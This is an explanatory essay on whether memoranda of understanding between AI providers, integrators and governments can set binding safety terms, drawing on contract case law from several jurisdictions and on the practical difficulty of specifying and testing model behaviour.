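# Can memoranda of understanding between companies set binding safety terms for AI models?

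## What is a memorandum of understanding, and what other documents govern a model's use?

A memorandum of understanding is a signed document in which two parties record what they intend to do together, usually before they have negotiated a full contract. Businesses use memoranda to settle the outline of a deal, and governments use them to describe cooperation that neither side wants to litigate over. Many include a sentence denying legal effect, but this is optional, and courts have sometimes enforced memoranda.

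In the AI industry, companies can sign a memorandum at the start of a supply relationship, when one has developed a model and another wants to build it into a product. They can also sign one partway through a relationship. OpenAI and Microsoft were already partners when they announced a "non-binding memorandum of understanding" for the next phase of their partnership, with a definitive agreement to follow (OpenAI, 2025). Some memoranda mention safety, such as who checks the model's output or what happens after an accident. Whether anyone could hold a signatory to such a term depends partly on who the parties are, how the model reaches the product, and which other documents apply to it.

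### Providers, integrators and deployers

The supplier provides a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and which companies can build into many products. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), from the law firm, summarises European Commission guidelines that include a rough numerical test. A model probably qualifies if it can generate language, images or video and its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it. A model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however large it is.

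The model provider develops the model and supplies it to others. The integrator builds that model into its own product or service. *Article 3*, the European Commission's copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, calls the integrator a "downstream provider", whether the model is its own or comes from another company "based on contractual relations". The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished product, such as a hospital, bank or ministry. One company can hold two or all three of these roles.

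According to *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Whoever integrates the model chooses those components and so controls many practical safety measures, including the approval screen, the log of past requests and the limits on who may sign in. A provider that wants these measures has to ask the integrator for them.

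Under the Commission's guidelines, as Freshfields explain, an integrator also becomes a model provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Ordinary customisation uses far less. Private terms can also change who counts as the provider. If a provider supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes use on the EU market, an integrator that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the provider's legal role.

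### How the model reaches the product

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays on the provider's servers and the integrator never holds a copy. The integrator's software sends each request over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and receives the answer the same way.

Customers often use a model through a third company. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud service Bedrock. This can limit what the developer sees. Under an older version of the Bedrock terms between Anthropic and its customers, Amazon passed on usage data, such as the volume of requests and notices that someone had submitted harmful content, but not the customer's content itself.

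Some customers, especially those with secret or sensitive data, want to run the model on their own closed network. The provider or its partner then installs a copy on machines the customer controls, and the provider may know nothing about what happens there unless the customer reports it.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the model without the provider's help. The provider may not know who its integrators are.

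### An invented example

The following case is invented. Provider A supplies a general-purpose model. Company B, an integrator, builds it into medication-ordering software for clinics and pays A $2 million a year. The clinics are the deployers. A and B have signed a two-page memorandum with four safety terms:

- A pharmacist approves each order.
- Patients do not use the model directly.
- B reports incidents "promptly".
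- B does "appropriate testing" before each model update.

The last two terms describe B's own conduct, while the first two depend on other people. The pharmacist presumably works for a clinic or pharmacy that has not signed the memorandum. Unlike A, B can ensure the first term is met by designing the software so that no order goes out without a pharmacist's approval, by requiring the same in its customers' contracts, or both.

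### The documents around one product

The memorandum is seldom the only paper that bears on a product like B's.

| Document | Who signs or accepts it | What it usually holds |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Provider and integrator | Shared intentions, the outline of the deal, sometimes safety terms |
| Definitive agreement | Provider and integrator | Price, service, liability, grounds for ending the deal |
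| Usage policy | The provider writes it; the integrator accepts it through the main contract | Permitted and forbidden uses |
| Licence | The provider grants it; the integrator signs it or accepts it by downloading the model | Permission to use the model, with conditions |
| Customer contract | Integrator and deployer | Terms for the finished product |
| Safety framework | Nobody; the developer publishes it | How the developer will assess and limit severe risks |

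The same companies sign the memorandum first and the definitive agreement later. Drafters often declare a commercial memorandum non-binding except for a short list of clauses, typically confidentiality, publicity, termination, a duty to negotiate in good faith and a promise not to seek rival partners for a limited time. A safety term that is not on the list is non-binding. The definitive agreement then commonly includes a clause replacing all earlier understandings, so A and B would need to copy their four terms into it to keep them.

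A usage policy becomes binding through another document. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, customers and their users may use the service only if they comply with the company's usage policy, its policy on supported countries and its service-specific terms. The contract incorporates these documents and an addendum on data processing by reference, which means that naming them makes them part of the contract. A business that signs it therefore accepts five documents, including the contract itself. Anthropic offers to email customers when it updates any of them.

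Those updates differ from changes to a memorandum, which A and B can make only together. The older Bedrock terms allowed Anthropic to change its policy without a new signature from the customer. A provider with that power can tighten or loosen a safety rule overnight.

A licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else. When a model runs on the provider's servers, the licence may be a few lines in the definitive agreement, but an open-weight model's licence is a separate document and may be the only legal link between the provider and a company it has never heard of. Open-weight licences can include safety terms. EU law exempts the providers of some open-source models from certain duties, and Freshfields report that providers can restrict dangerous uses in a licence and keep that exemption, provided the restrictions are specific, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

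B's contracts with its clinics are the only documents in the table that bind the deployer directly, and A is not a party to them. Providers try to bind deployers indirectly with a flow-down clause, which requires the integrator to put the same terms into its contracts with its customers. The clause may be weaker, as in the older Bedrock terms, which required the customer to use "reasonable efforts" to make its users comply with the policy but not to promise that they would.

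A safety framework is an unsigned document that a developer writes, publishes and can revise. Company B may have chosen company A's model because of A's framework, but that alone does not make the framework a term of their agreement.

### What turns a paper into a contract

A document can be a binding contract whatever its title, provided it meets a few requirements. One side must have made an offer that the other accepted. Both must have intended to be bound, which courts generally judge from the parties' words and conduct rather than their private thoughts. The terms must be certain enough for a court to tell what each side has to do. American and English law, unlike French and German law, also generally require consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something in return for what it gets.

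Under another rule, called privity, generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. A patient harmed by B's software is not a party to the memorandum or to B's contract with the clinic.

### The wording of published memoranda

Companies rarely publish the memoranda they sign with each other, so the best public examples are between AI developers and governments. Their drafters had different concerns from those of two companies, such as a ministry's need to avoid appearing to promise future public contracts to a favoured firm. But these memoranda still show how lawyers on both sides write about safety when they do not want to create a duty.

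The UK government has signed several memoranda of understanding with AI companies. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) was the first to describe itself as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) closes with the same words. Its section on technical information says the two sides "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, then lists what this "may include". OpenAI described the memorandum on its website as containing "non-binding commitments to explore" various projects. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*, the government and the Canadian developer "commit to exploring opportunities". "Commit" is a firm verb, but it would be hard to show that a party had failed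 to explore opportunities.

The fullest terms are in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). It runs for 36 months, obliges neither side to pursue any particular commercial agreement and creates no financial commitments. Some of its promises are still fairly concrete. British scientists "will receive priority access" to several of the company's research tools, and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, is to have priority technical access to the company's most advanced ones. In a commercial contract, "will receive" would normally create a duty, but the general terms at the end of the memorandum remove that effect.

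Other governments have reached the same result with different wording. The Australian Government (2026) and Anthropic signed a statement of intent that is "not intended to have legal effect", yet it includes the unqualified statement that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with official expectations for data centres. In October 2026, Anthropic signed a further memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry and pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models for safety and security (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*).

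In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the institute's parent agency, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that each memorandum "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement did not mention legal effect, but Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, called the memoranda "non-legally binding agreements".

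According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. An agreement that probably binds nobody can therefore organise a good deal of work while both sides want it to continue, but it gives each side little way to hold the other to it when priorities change. NIST announced in the same release that the earlier partnerships had new terms reflecting the current administration's AI plan, and a spokesperson told Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that they now "reflect updated MOUs". NIST still described the product improvements resulting from the testing as "voluntary".

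A public pledge is looser still. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a set of safety commitments at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies the commitments as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". President Trump called them "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing them, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

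A published memorandum between the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI, signed in October 2025, is worded quite differently. The Attorney General supervises charities in the state, and the memorandum concerns OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit arm. The operative part opens with "It is therefore agreed", and OpenAI accepted a list of terms, several of them on safety. A safety committee of its nonprofit parent keeps the authority to halt a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The nonprofit must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a change of control. In return, and on condition that OpenAI's information was accurate, the Attorney General "shall not object" to the restructuring.

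The memorandum has the same title as the British and Australian papers, but its closing clauses are those of a contract. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, the signatories confirm that they have authority to bind their side, and the memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing. It never uses the phrase "legally binding", so a judge deciding its legal force would need to work from clauses like these.

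## When does a court treat a memorandum as a contract?

English courts give little weight to what a preliminary document is called, according to *Pre-contractual documents* (2023), a note from the London law firm RPC, and American judges broadly agree. They look at the parties' words and conduct, and at how much the document leaves open.

A court may find that a memorandum is a complete contract, that it has no legal force, or that it binds the companies only to keep negotiating in good faith. The last finding would not bind them to the safety terms under negotiation. For example, a company can keep a promise to negotiate about pharmacist approval without any pharmacist ever approving an order.

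### New York

The leading New York case concerned a loan. In 1982 Tribune Company, which owned the New York *Daily News*, wanted to sell the newspaper's building and, for tax reasons, borrow a matching sum by year-end. Five of the six lenders it approached refused. The sixth, the pension insurer Teachers, sent a commitment letter offering $76 million over 14 years at 15.25%, with a two-page summary of terms. Under the letter, Tribune's signature would create "a binding agreement between us". Tribune's outside lawyer advised against accepting that wording, but Tribune signed, adding that its acceptance was subject to board approval and satisfactory final documents.

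Interest rates then fell steeply. Tribune refused to meet Teachers to finish the paperwork unless Teachers accepted a new condition, that Tribune could keep the loan off its balance sheet. Teachers sued and won. Judge Leval (1987), in *Teachers Ins. and Annuity Ass'n v. Tribune Co*, distinguished two kinds of binding preliminary agreement, which later courts named Type I and Type II.

In a Type I agreement, the parties have settled everything they think needs negotiating but want a more formal document. Either side can demand performance even if nobody ever writes that document. In a Type II agreement, the parties have settled the major terms and committed themselves to negotiate the rest in good faith. Neither side can demand performance of the final deal, but each can demand that the other negotiate towards a contract that includes the agreed terms. Neither side may abandon the talks or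 insist on conditions that conflict with those terms. If honest differences over the remaining terms prevent a final contract, nobody is in breach.

Leval took his factors from earlier federal appeals decisions on whether a deal was already complete, but weighed them differently for a promise to negotiate.

| What the court examines | Type I: is the bargain already complete? | Type II: did the parties bind themselves to negotiate the rest? |
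|---|---|---|
| Wording | A statement that nothing binds until both sides sign can rule out a contract | Words such as "binding agreement" count most, and a need for later approval does not cancel them |
| Context | Not a separate factor | Why the parties wanted a commitment at that moment |
| Open terms | Any open term is strong evidence against a contract | Minor terms may stay open if the paper settles the major ones |
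| Part performance | Suggests that the parties thought they had a contract | Suggests the same, though a party may perform merely to help the deal along |
| Custom | Do parties usually make this kind of contract in a formal document? | Does the trade treat this kind of preliminary paper as binding? |

Leval started from a strong presumption that Tribune's letter was not binding, because it had open terms, required future approvals and anticipated final documents. The letter's wording overcame that presumption. Tribune also knew how to write a non-binding letter. A few days earlier, it had signed a letter of intent with the building's buyer that was expressly "not a binding agreement".

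New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has been less enthusiastic about the two types. IDT and Tyco sued each other over a memorandum of understanding on telecommunications capacity, then settled in 2000 with an agreement that called for further contracts. Judge Jones (2009), in *IDT Corp. v. Tyco Group*, held that negotiating and signing those contracts was a precondition to the parties' obligations. In a footnote, the court rejected "rigid" classification into types and preferred to ask whether the parties expected to negotiate later agreements and whether performance depended on concluding them. In the same footnote, as Mondaq's *Enforcing Preliminary Agreements Under New York Federal Law* points out, the court said it did not disagree with the reasoning behind Leval's types. The companies kept negotiating, and IDT sued again in 2010. In that second case, summarised in Justia's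 *IDT Corp. v Tyco Group, S.A.R.L* (2014), the court held that the duty to negotiate had ended, without a breach by either side, when the parties reached a "good faith impasse".

Memoranda have fared poorly under the 2009 question. In *Offit v Herman* (2015), decided by the Appellate Division, First Department, the parties had signed a memorandum of understanding to settle several family lawsuits. It recorded an "agreement in principle, subject to documentation acceptable to the parties and court approval", and a lawyer for one of the plaintiffs had earlier conceded that it was only an agreement to agree. The court refused to enforce the memorandum or to find a duty to negotiate. The Commercial Division Blog's *Memorandum of Understanding Found to be Unenforceable Agreement to Agree* (2018) reports that another New York appeal court reached the same result in *Doller v. Prescott*.

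Detail alone does not make a memorandum binding if the deal depends on a later contract. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a Canadian bank's 15-page summary of terms for a C$22 million credit. The bank had signed it, and the borrowers had paid C$150,000 on accepting it. The bank later broke off talks, and the appeal court dismissed the borrowers' claim because the credit was to take effect only once both sides had signed the loan documents.

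But a company's conduct can show that it meant a preliminary document to be binding. *When and how to pull levers*, by Massaro, Scott and Melchionna, discusses a 2008 case in which the builder IBEX started work for the retailer Bed Bath & Beyond based on a letter of intent. The appeal court held that IBEX had shown it meant the letter to be binding by going ahead without the full construction contract.

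### Delaware

Delaware's courts recognised Type II agreements later than New York's federal judges did, and awarded far larger damages for breaking one. In late 2005 SIGA Technologies, a small drug developer, was running out of money. It owned ST-246, an antiviral for smallpox, and thought it needed another $16 million to finish developing it. SIGA negotiated a term sheet for a licence with PharmAthene, another biodefence company. PharmAthene would get exclusive worldwide rights and pay a $6 million fee, up to $10 million more as the drug passed milestones, and royalties of 8% to 12%. The footer on the sheet was "Non Binding Terms". Nobody signed it, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Update* (2013), although a heading in the later judgment refers to the parties signing.

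The companies then turned to a merger. In March 2006 PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million under a loan agreement, and in June they signed a merger agreement. Both were ordinary binding contracts with the term sheet attached. In each, the companies promised that if the merger failed they would "negotiate in good faith with the intention of executing a definitive License Agreement" on the term sheet's terms.

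Within weeks SIGA won a $5.4 million government award, and its chief financial officer emailed a colleague that "it is a damn shame we had to merge". A $16.5 million contract followed in September. SIGA ended the merger agreement in October, after its deadline had passed, and two weeks later announced that the drug had fully protected primates in a trial. When PharmAthene asked for the licence, SIGA sent back a draft that, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, raised the upfront payment from the term sheet's $6 million to $100 million, and milestone payments from $10 million to $235 million. SIGA's lawyer added that if PharmAthene insisted on treating the term sheet as binding, the two sides had "nothing more to talk about", and PharmAthene sued.

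In 2013, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for PharmAthene because SIGA had broken its promise in the two signed agreements to seek a licence on economic terms substantially similar to those in the term sheet. The court did not hold that the term sheet was itself a contract. SIGA was free to propose changes, but it was liable because its terms were drastically different and it proposed them in bad faith, which the court defined as "the conscious doing of a wrong because of dishonest purpose or moral obliquity".

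The court then had to decide which damages to allow for bad-faith negotiation. New York courts usually award only reliance damages, which cover the money a party wasted on the talks. The Delaware judges allowed expectation damages, which put the injured party where performance of the deal would have put it, provided the trial judge found that the parties would have reached a deal if not for the bad faith. The trial judge had already made that finding, and on reconsideration he awarded PharmAthene $113 million.

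SIGA appealed again, arguing that profits from a drug not yet on the market were guesswork. In *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc*, Justice Seitz (2015) upheld the award for the majority. PharmAthene had to prove with reasonable certainty that it would have made some profit, but the amount could be an estimate, particularly since SIGA's conduct had created the uncertainty. SIGA put the award at about $195 million, including interest to January 2015, and PharmAthene (2017) reported receiving about $217.1 million in total.

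One justice dissented, objecting that the ruling "transforms an agreement to negotiate for a contract into the contract itself", a passage quoted in Weil's *Beware the Type II Preliminary Agreement*. That overstates the result for most deals. Jones Day called the facts highly unusual, and Richter, Simmons and Weinstein, in *Negotiation in Good Faith*, expect later courts to weigh how much the parties had settled and how uncertain the profits were. The SIGA term sheet set a price for almost everything. A promise that a pharmacist will approve each order produces no comparable stream of profit, so a company that lost that promise because the other side negotiated in bad faith would find it much harder to prove large damages.

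Seven years later the same court defined the limits of a Type II agreement. In settling a patent dispute with the phone network Sprint, the cable company Cox had agreed that before it offered mobile service it would sign a definitive agreement making Sprint its exclusive supplier for 36 months, "on terms to be mutually agreed upon". T-Mobile bought Sprint and bid for the work. Cox estimated that T-Mobile's revised offer would cost $90 million more than Verizon's, and chose Verizon.

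In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. T-Mobile US, Inc*, the trial judge barred Cox from offering mobile service with any network except T-Mobile until the two companies had a deal. On appeal, Justice Traynor (2022) lifted the ban. The clause left open material terms such as price, so it obliged Cox only to negotiate in good faith for a 36-month exclusive deal. If those talks failed, Cox could go elsewhere. The court split three to two (Potter Anderson). The case went back to the trial judge to decide whether the companies had negotiated in good faith, and Traynor (2023) refused Cox's request for an early appeal over T-Mobile's additional claims.

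Safety clauses often resemble the clause in *Cox*. Suppose two companies write that "before launch, the parties will agree a testing plan". After *Cox*, a Delaware judge could well read this as a duty to discuss the plan in good faith, which would not bar a launch if the talks fail. A provider that wants the launch to wait should write a separate promise not to launch.

### England

English judges presume that businesses intend their agreements to be binding, and a party that denies this has to prove otherwise. Clear wording in the agreement is enough proof. In *Rose and Frank v. Crompton*, which reached the House of Lords in the 1920s, two English paper manufacturers and their New York distributor had signed a memorandum about future dealings. They wrote that it was not a legal agreement, that courts in neither country had jurisdiction over it, and that it only recorded intentions to which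 they "honourably pledge themselves". When the manufacturers ended the arrangement without the agreed notice, the distributor could not enforce the memorandum. But the Lords held that each specific order the manufacturers had accepted from the distributor was an ordinary binding contract, even though the memorandum was not.

*Kleinwort Benson v. Malaysia Mining* (1989) concerned a letter of comfort, in which a parent company reassures a lender about its subsidiary without guaranteeing the debt. Malaysia Mining wrote to the bank Kleinwort Benson that it was "our policy" to ensure that its metal-trading subsidiary could always meet its liabilities. The tin market collapsed, the subsidiary failed, and the parent refused to pay. The Court of Appeal read the sentence as a true statement of the parent's policy when it was written, not as a promise to keep that policy. The court took into account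 that the parent had earlier refused to give a guarantee. Much writing about AI safety is worded in the same way. If a provider states in a memorandum that "it is our policy to test each model before release", an English court could hold that the provider had promised nothing about the next model.

English courts are less willing than Delaware courts to enforce a duty to negotiate. In *Walford v. Miles* (1992), the sellers of a photographic processing business promised one buyer that they would stop talking to anybody else, then sold to a rival. The House of Lords held that a bare agreement to negotiate is unenforceable, since each side is entitled to pursue its own interests and a court cannot tell when a party has a proper reason to walk away. A promise not to negotiate with others, called a lock-out agreement, can bind if it runs for a fixed period and the other side gives something for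 it. The sellers' promise set no period, so it did not bind them. Later judges have been more willing to enforce a promise to talk when it is part of a binding contract. In 2014, for example, the High Court enforced a clause requiring four weeks of "friendly discussion" before arbitration.

Companies' conduct can override even a clause that postpones a contract's legal effect. RTS, a maker of automated equipment, began building a packaging line for the dairy company Müller under a letter of intent. The draft of the full contract provided that it would have no effect until both sides had signed and exchanged copies, which they never did. RTS carried on with the work and Müller made payments. After a dispute, the Supreme Court held in *RTS v. Müller* (2010) that the companies had waived the requirement by their conduct and had a contract on the terms agreed in the draft.

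In a more recent case, the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court in May 2023 that heads of terms, the usual British name for an outline of a deal, had not created a binding lease. Fenwick Elliott's *Pretoria Energy Company (Chittering) Ltd v Blankney Estates Ltd* reports that an energy company and a landowner signed the document in November 2013 for a 25-year lease of a derelict factory site at £150,000 a year. They did not mark it "subject to contract", the standard English phrase for keeping a deal non-binding, but they did provide for a formal agreement within a month of planning consent. Osborne Clarke's *Heads of terms in England and Wales* explains that this provision was not decisive on its own, because parties sometimes want a formal agreement only to put an existing deal into legal language. RPC lists the other considerations, which included whether the document contained the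 essential commercial terms and a definite start date for the lease.

The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, in a dispute over South Korean broadcasting rights for football's Club World Cup. The streaming company DAZN had accepted an offer from the Korean company Coupang by email, with a full contract to follow. The court held that the companies had already made a contract through their emails.

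### Germany and France

German courts ask whether the parties intended to be legally bound, and a letter of intent usually fails that test. The Civil Code adds two rules for cases of doubt. A contract does not exist until the parties have settled every point on which either of them wanted agreement. If they have agreed to put the contract in a formal document, it does not exist until they have done so. Courts generally do not apply the first rule when both sides have performed anyway.

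German law also protects companies during negotiations. They owe each other a duty of consideration, and a company that breaches it is liable for *culpa in contrahendo*, or fault in contracting. A company can breach this duty by leading the other to regard the contract as certain and then breaking off talks without good reason. It normally has to repay what the other company spent in reliance on the deal, but not the profit that company expected.

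Under article 1112 of the French Civil Code, companies may start, conduct and break off negotiations freely, but they must do so in good faith, and they cannot contract out of that duty. In 2003 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, limited the damages for breaching it. The owners of a clothing company had kept one buyer, Alain Manoukian, in talks while they arranged a sale to another. The court awarded Manoukian its wasted costs but nothing for the lost chance of profiting from the purchase, and the Code now contains the same limit. PharmAthene would therefore have recovered far less under French law than it did in Delaware.

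French judges can be more willing than English ones to treat weakly worded promises as legally binding. The clothing chain Camaïeu had written to a competitor, undertaking, if only "morally", not to copy the competitor's products. In 2007 the Cour de cassation held that Camaïeu had shown a clear and deliberate will to bind itself, and that the undertaking had legal force. A French court could therefore enforce an AI company's safety promises even if the company had described them as moral commitments.

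### Binding and non-binding clauses in one memorandum

A court can treat some terms of a memorandum as binding and others as not. In *Pretoria Energy Company (Chittering) Ltd v Blankney Estates Ltd* (vLex), both sides accepted that the clause barring talks with third parties until 31 July 2014 was binding, though they disputed the lease terms in the same document. The court called this situation unusual. American drafters often state which terms are binding. In *Northern Stamping, Inc. v Monomoy Capital Partners, L.P.* (Appellate Division, First Department, 2015), two companies hoped to buy a parts manufacturer together. Under their letter, all terms outside certain sections were "statements of present intention" that were not enforceable against one of them, the investment firm Monomoy. The court applied that sentence as written and found no duty to pursue the purchase jointly.

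Weil warns that under Delaware law a label such as "non-binding" may rule out only the final deal and leave a duty to negotiate in place, even if nobody wrote that duty down. Its model clause therefore provides that either side may end talks at any time for any reason, that no later conduct or correspondence can change the memorandum's status, and that only a signed definitive agreement creates a contract.

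Drafters who want safety terms to bind can add them to the list of exceptions to the memorandum's non-binding clause. English and American law also require consideration for those terms, such as early access to the model. Drafters can also attach the memorandum to a contract that is already binding, as SIGA and PharmAthene did with their term sheet. The parties' obligations then depend on how the contract refers to the attached terms. SIGA had promised to negotiate a licence on those terms. If the companies had instead promised to carry them out, PharmAthene could have sued for breach of the terms themselves.

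### The A–B memorandum in two versions

The disputes above concerned loans, drugs, packaging machines and phone networks, not AI models, so applying them to companies A and B is an inference. Suppose both versions of the invented memorandum anticipate a full contract. The first contains no statement about legal effect. The second includes the sentence "Apart from the confidentiality clause, this memorandum is not legally binding." A is already supplying the model and B is paying for it. B then releases software that sends out orders without a pharmacist's approval.

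| Governing law | No statement about legal effect | With the non-binding clause |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Uncertain. Supply and payment suggest a contract, but the safety terms fail if performance depended on signing the full one | The safety terms do not bind, and a duty to negotiate them is unlikely |
| Delaware | Uncertain as a complete contract. A duty to negotiate in good faith is likelier if the paper settles the major terms | The safety terms do not bind, but a duty to negotiate may survive because the clause does not exclude it |
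| England | Probably a contract, given the commercial setting and the performance, unless the parties wrote "subject to contract" | The safety terms do not bind, and there is no duty to negotiate |
| Germany | Doubtful while points remain open, but performance by both sides favours a contract | The safety terms do not bind. B may owe A's wasted costs if it led A to count on the full contract and left without good reason |
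| France | Depends on what both sides intended, and firm undertakings can bind | The safety terms probably do not bind, but B must still negotiate in good faith |

In the second version, A and B probably still have a contract for the supply of the model. A has delivered a service at an agreed price, much as the paper manufacturers in *Rose and Frank* accepted orders. A court could order B to pay for the model and still refuse to enforce the requirement for a pharmacist's approval, because the parties expressly kept that term out of their bargain. *RTS v. Müller* would probably not help A, because the clause there postponed a contract until signature, and the companies acted as if they had already signed. Here the clause permanently denies legal effect, and paying for a model is consistent with treating the safety terms as voluntary.

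A's best argument in Delaware is that B still has a duty to negotiate in good faith. A can argue that B breaches this duty if it refuses to discuss pharmacist approval, or will sign the full contract only if patients can use the model directly. But the duty governs B's conduct in the talks, so B does not breach it merely by sending out an order that no pharmacist has checked. B could also accept pharmacist approval in principle, disagree honestly about who pays for the pharmacists, and leave without a contract, while its software remains in the clinics throughout.

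A has a stronger position under the first version, particularly in England. If the memorandum is a contract, the release itself may be a breach, and A does not need to prove anything about B's motives. The term "A pharmacist approves each order" is also specific enough for a judge to check against B's records, while "promptly" and "appropriate testing" may not be.

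## How precise must a safety term be?

Even if A and B both intend "appropriate testing" to be a legal duty, a court may be unable to say what B had to test, which lawyers call a problem of certainty.

### Certainty and gaps

The House of Lords enforced a loosely worded option to buy timber in *Hillas & Company Ltd v Arcos Ltd* (1932). Hillas, an English timber merchant, agreed to buy 22,000 standards (a measure of timber) of softwood "of fair specification" from Arcos, the company through which the Soviet government traded in England. The agreement also gave Hillas an option on 100,000 standards for the next year at 5% below the official price list. The option did not fix the kind, quality or size of the wood, all of which varied widely. Arcos then sold its whole output for that year to another buyer. When Hillas sued, Arcos argued that the option was too vague to be a contract. The Court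 of Appeal agreed, but the Lords restored a £30,000 judgment for Hillas. According to the case summary *WN Hillas and Co Ltd v Arcos Ltd*, the Lords filled the gaps with terms from the original purchase.

Eight years later the House of Lords, in *Scammell (G.) & Nephew Ltd v Ouston (H. C. & J. G.)* (1940), held that an agreement to sell a van was too vague to enforce. The buyers were to pay the balance "on hire purchase terms over a period of two years". Viscount Maugham said these words did not specify whether the seller or a finance company would provide the credit, what interest the buyers would pay or what would happen if they defaulted. He distinguished *Hillas* as a deal in a trade that both sides knew well, where judges are much readier to supply missing terms. "Appropriate testing" of medication software looks more like the hire purchase terms in *Scammell* than the timber terms in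 *Hillas*, because companies test AI models in many different ways and A and B have no earlier dealings to draw on.

The American test is similar. Under section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of the law, terms are certain enough if a court can use them to identify a breach and choose a remedy. According to a course outline from NYU Law, the parties can leave even essential terms open if they provide a way to settle them before performance is due.

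Courts fill some gaps more easily than others. If a contract sets no deadline, American judges usually imply a reasonable time, as LawShelf explains, so B's promise to report incidents "promptly" would probably be enforceable. A and B could still spend months arguing about whether nine days was prompt. But the word "reasonable" does not make every term enforceable. Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract* describes an English sale agreement that provided for payments over four years and any further period that the parties would "reasonably" agree. The Court of Appeal held the extension void because it required the parties to negotiate reasonably and did not set a reasonable period.

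The parties can make a safety term precise by referring to an outside document, such as a technical standard, if they say which version applies and what happens when the document changes. A provider's own safety framework is a poor choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had set quantitative thresholds for their deployment safeguards. None scored above 10%, and ten scored zero.

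Companies can also name an expert to settle a question later. In *Sudbrook Trading Estate v. Eggleton* (1982), a landlord tried to avoid selling under an option by refusing to appoint its valuer. The House of Lords had the court determine a fair price instead. A judge would find it harder to replace an expert whose personal judgment was essential to the clause, so a safety term should name a substitute.

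### Promises of effort

Companies that cannot guarantee a result often promise effort instead. In *Rhodia v. Huntsman* (2007), the English High Court suggested that "reasonable endeavours" probably requires a company to take one reasonable course, while "best endeavours" requires it to take all of them. In *Jet2.com v. Blackpool Airport* (2012), an airport had promised its best endeavours to promote an airline's low-cost services, and the Court of Appeal held that the airport had to accept the airline's flights outside normal hours, even at a loss to itself.

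American courts often distinguish less between such phrases. Delaware judges have read both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" as duties to take all reasonable steps. In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a brewer had broken a best-efforts promise by putting its own profits ahead of sales of a beer brand it had bought. The court also held that the brewer did not have to bankrupt itself for the brand.

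An efforts clause still needs a clear goal, because a judge would have to invent one for a promise like "best efforts to be safe." A judge could assess B's "best efforts to keep dangerous dosing errors below one in 1,000 orders" by looking at what B did and what else it could have done.

### Why AI behaviour is hard to specify

B's clinics may later use a different model from the one B tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers to judge start-up pitches from founders who differed only in name and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. One OpenAI model was still available under the same identifier after a year, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth.

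Facchini also examined the providers' terms and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and they appeared in documentation that providers could edit at any time. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice of a retirement when their stated period was six months, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.

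Behaviour can also change by accident or by chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of faults in 2025, which included routing errors affecting up to 16% of requests to one model. In the paper's small trial of Claude models, a piece of database code passed every test one day and failed a security check the next. Some identical prompts passed in one run and failed in another.

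If B promised that the model would never suggest a dangerous dose, B would be in breach at the first error. A more workable term sets a maximum error rate, and the test must be large enough to detect a higher one. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in one order in 1,000, and each error is independent of the others. Its chance of completing *n* test orders without an error is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% for 1,000 orders and about 5% for 3,000. A clean result on 1,000 orders is weak evidence that the model meets a limit below one in 1,000.

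Tests also go out of date as patients, drugs and software change, and developers can tune a product to questions they have seen. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and a fresh one. It also proposes a simple measure of drift, the probability that two consecutive versions choose different types of outcome for the same request:

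D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here *x* is a request and *g* is the type of outcome, such as answering or referring the case to a person. If an update changes the type of outcome for 60 of 3,000 test orders, *D* is about 2%. Someone has to inspect the changes, because they may be improvements. *D* also doesn't count a change from a safe dose to a dangerous one if the model answers both times.

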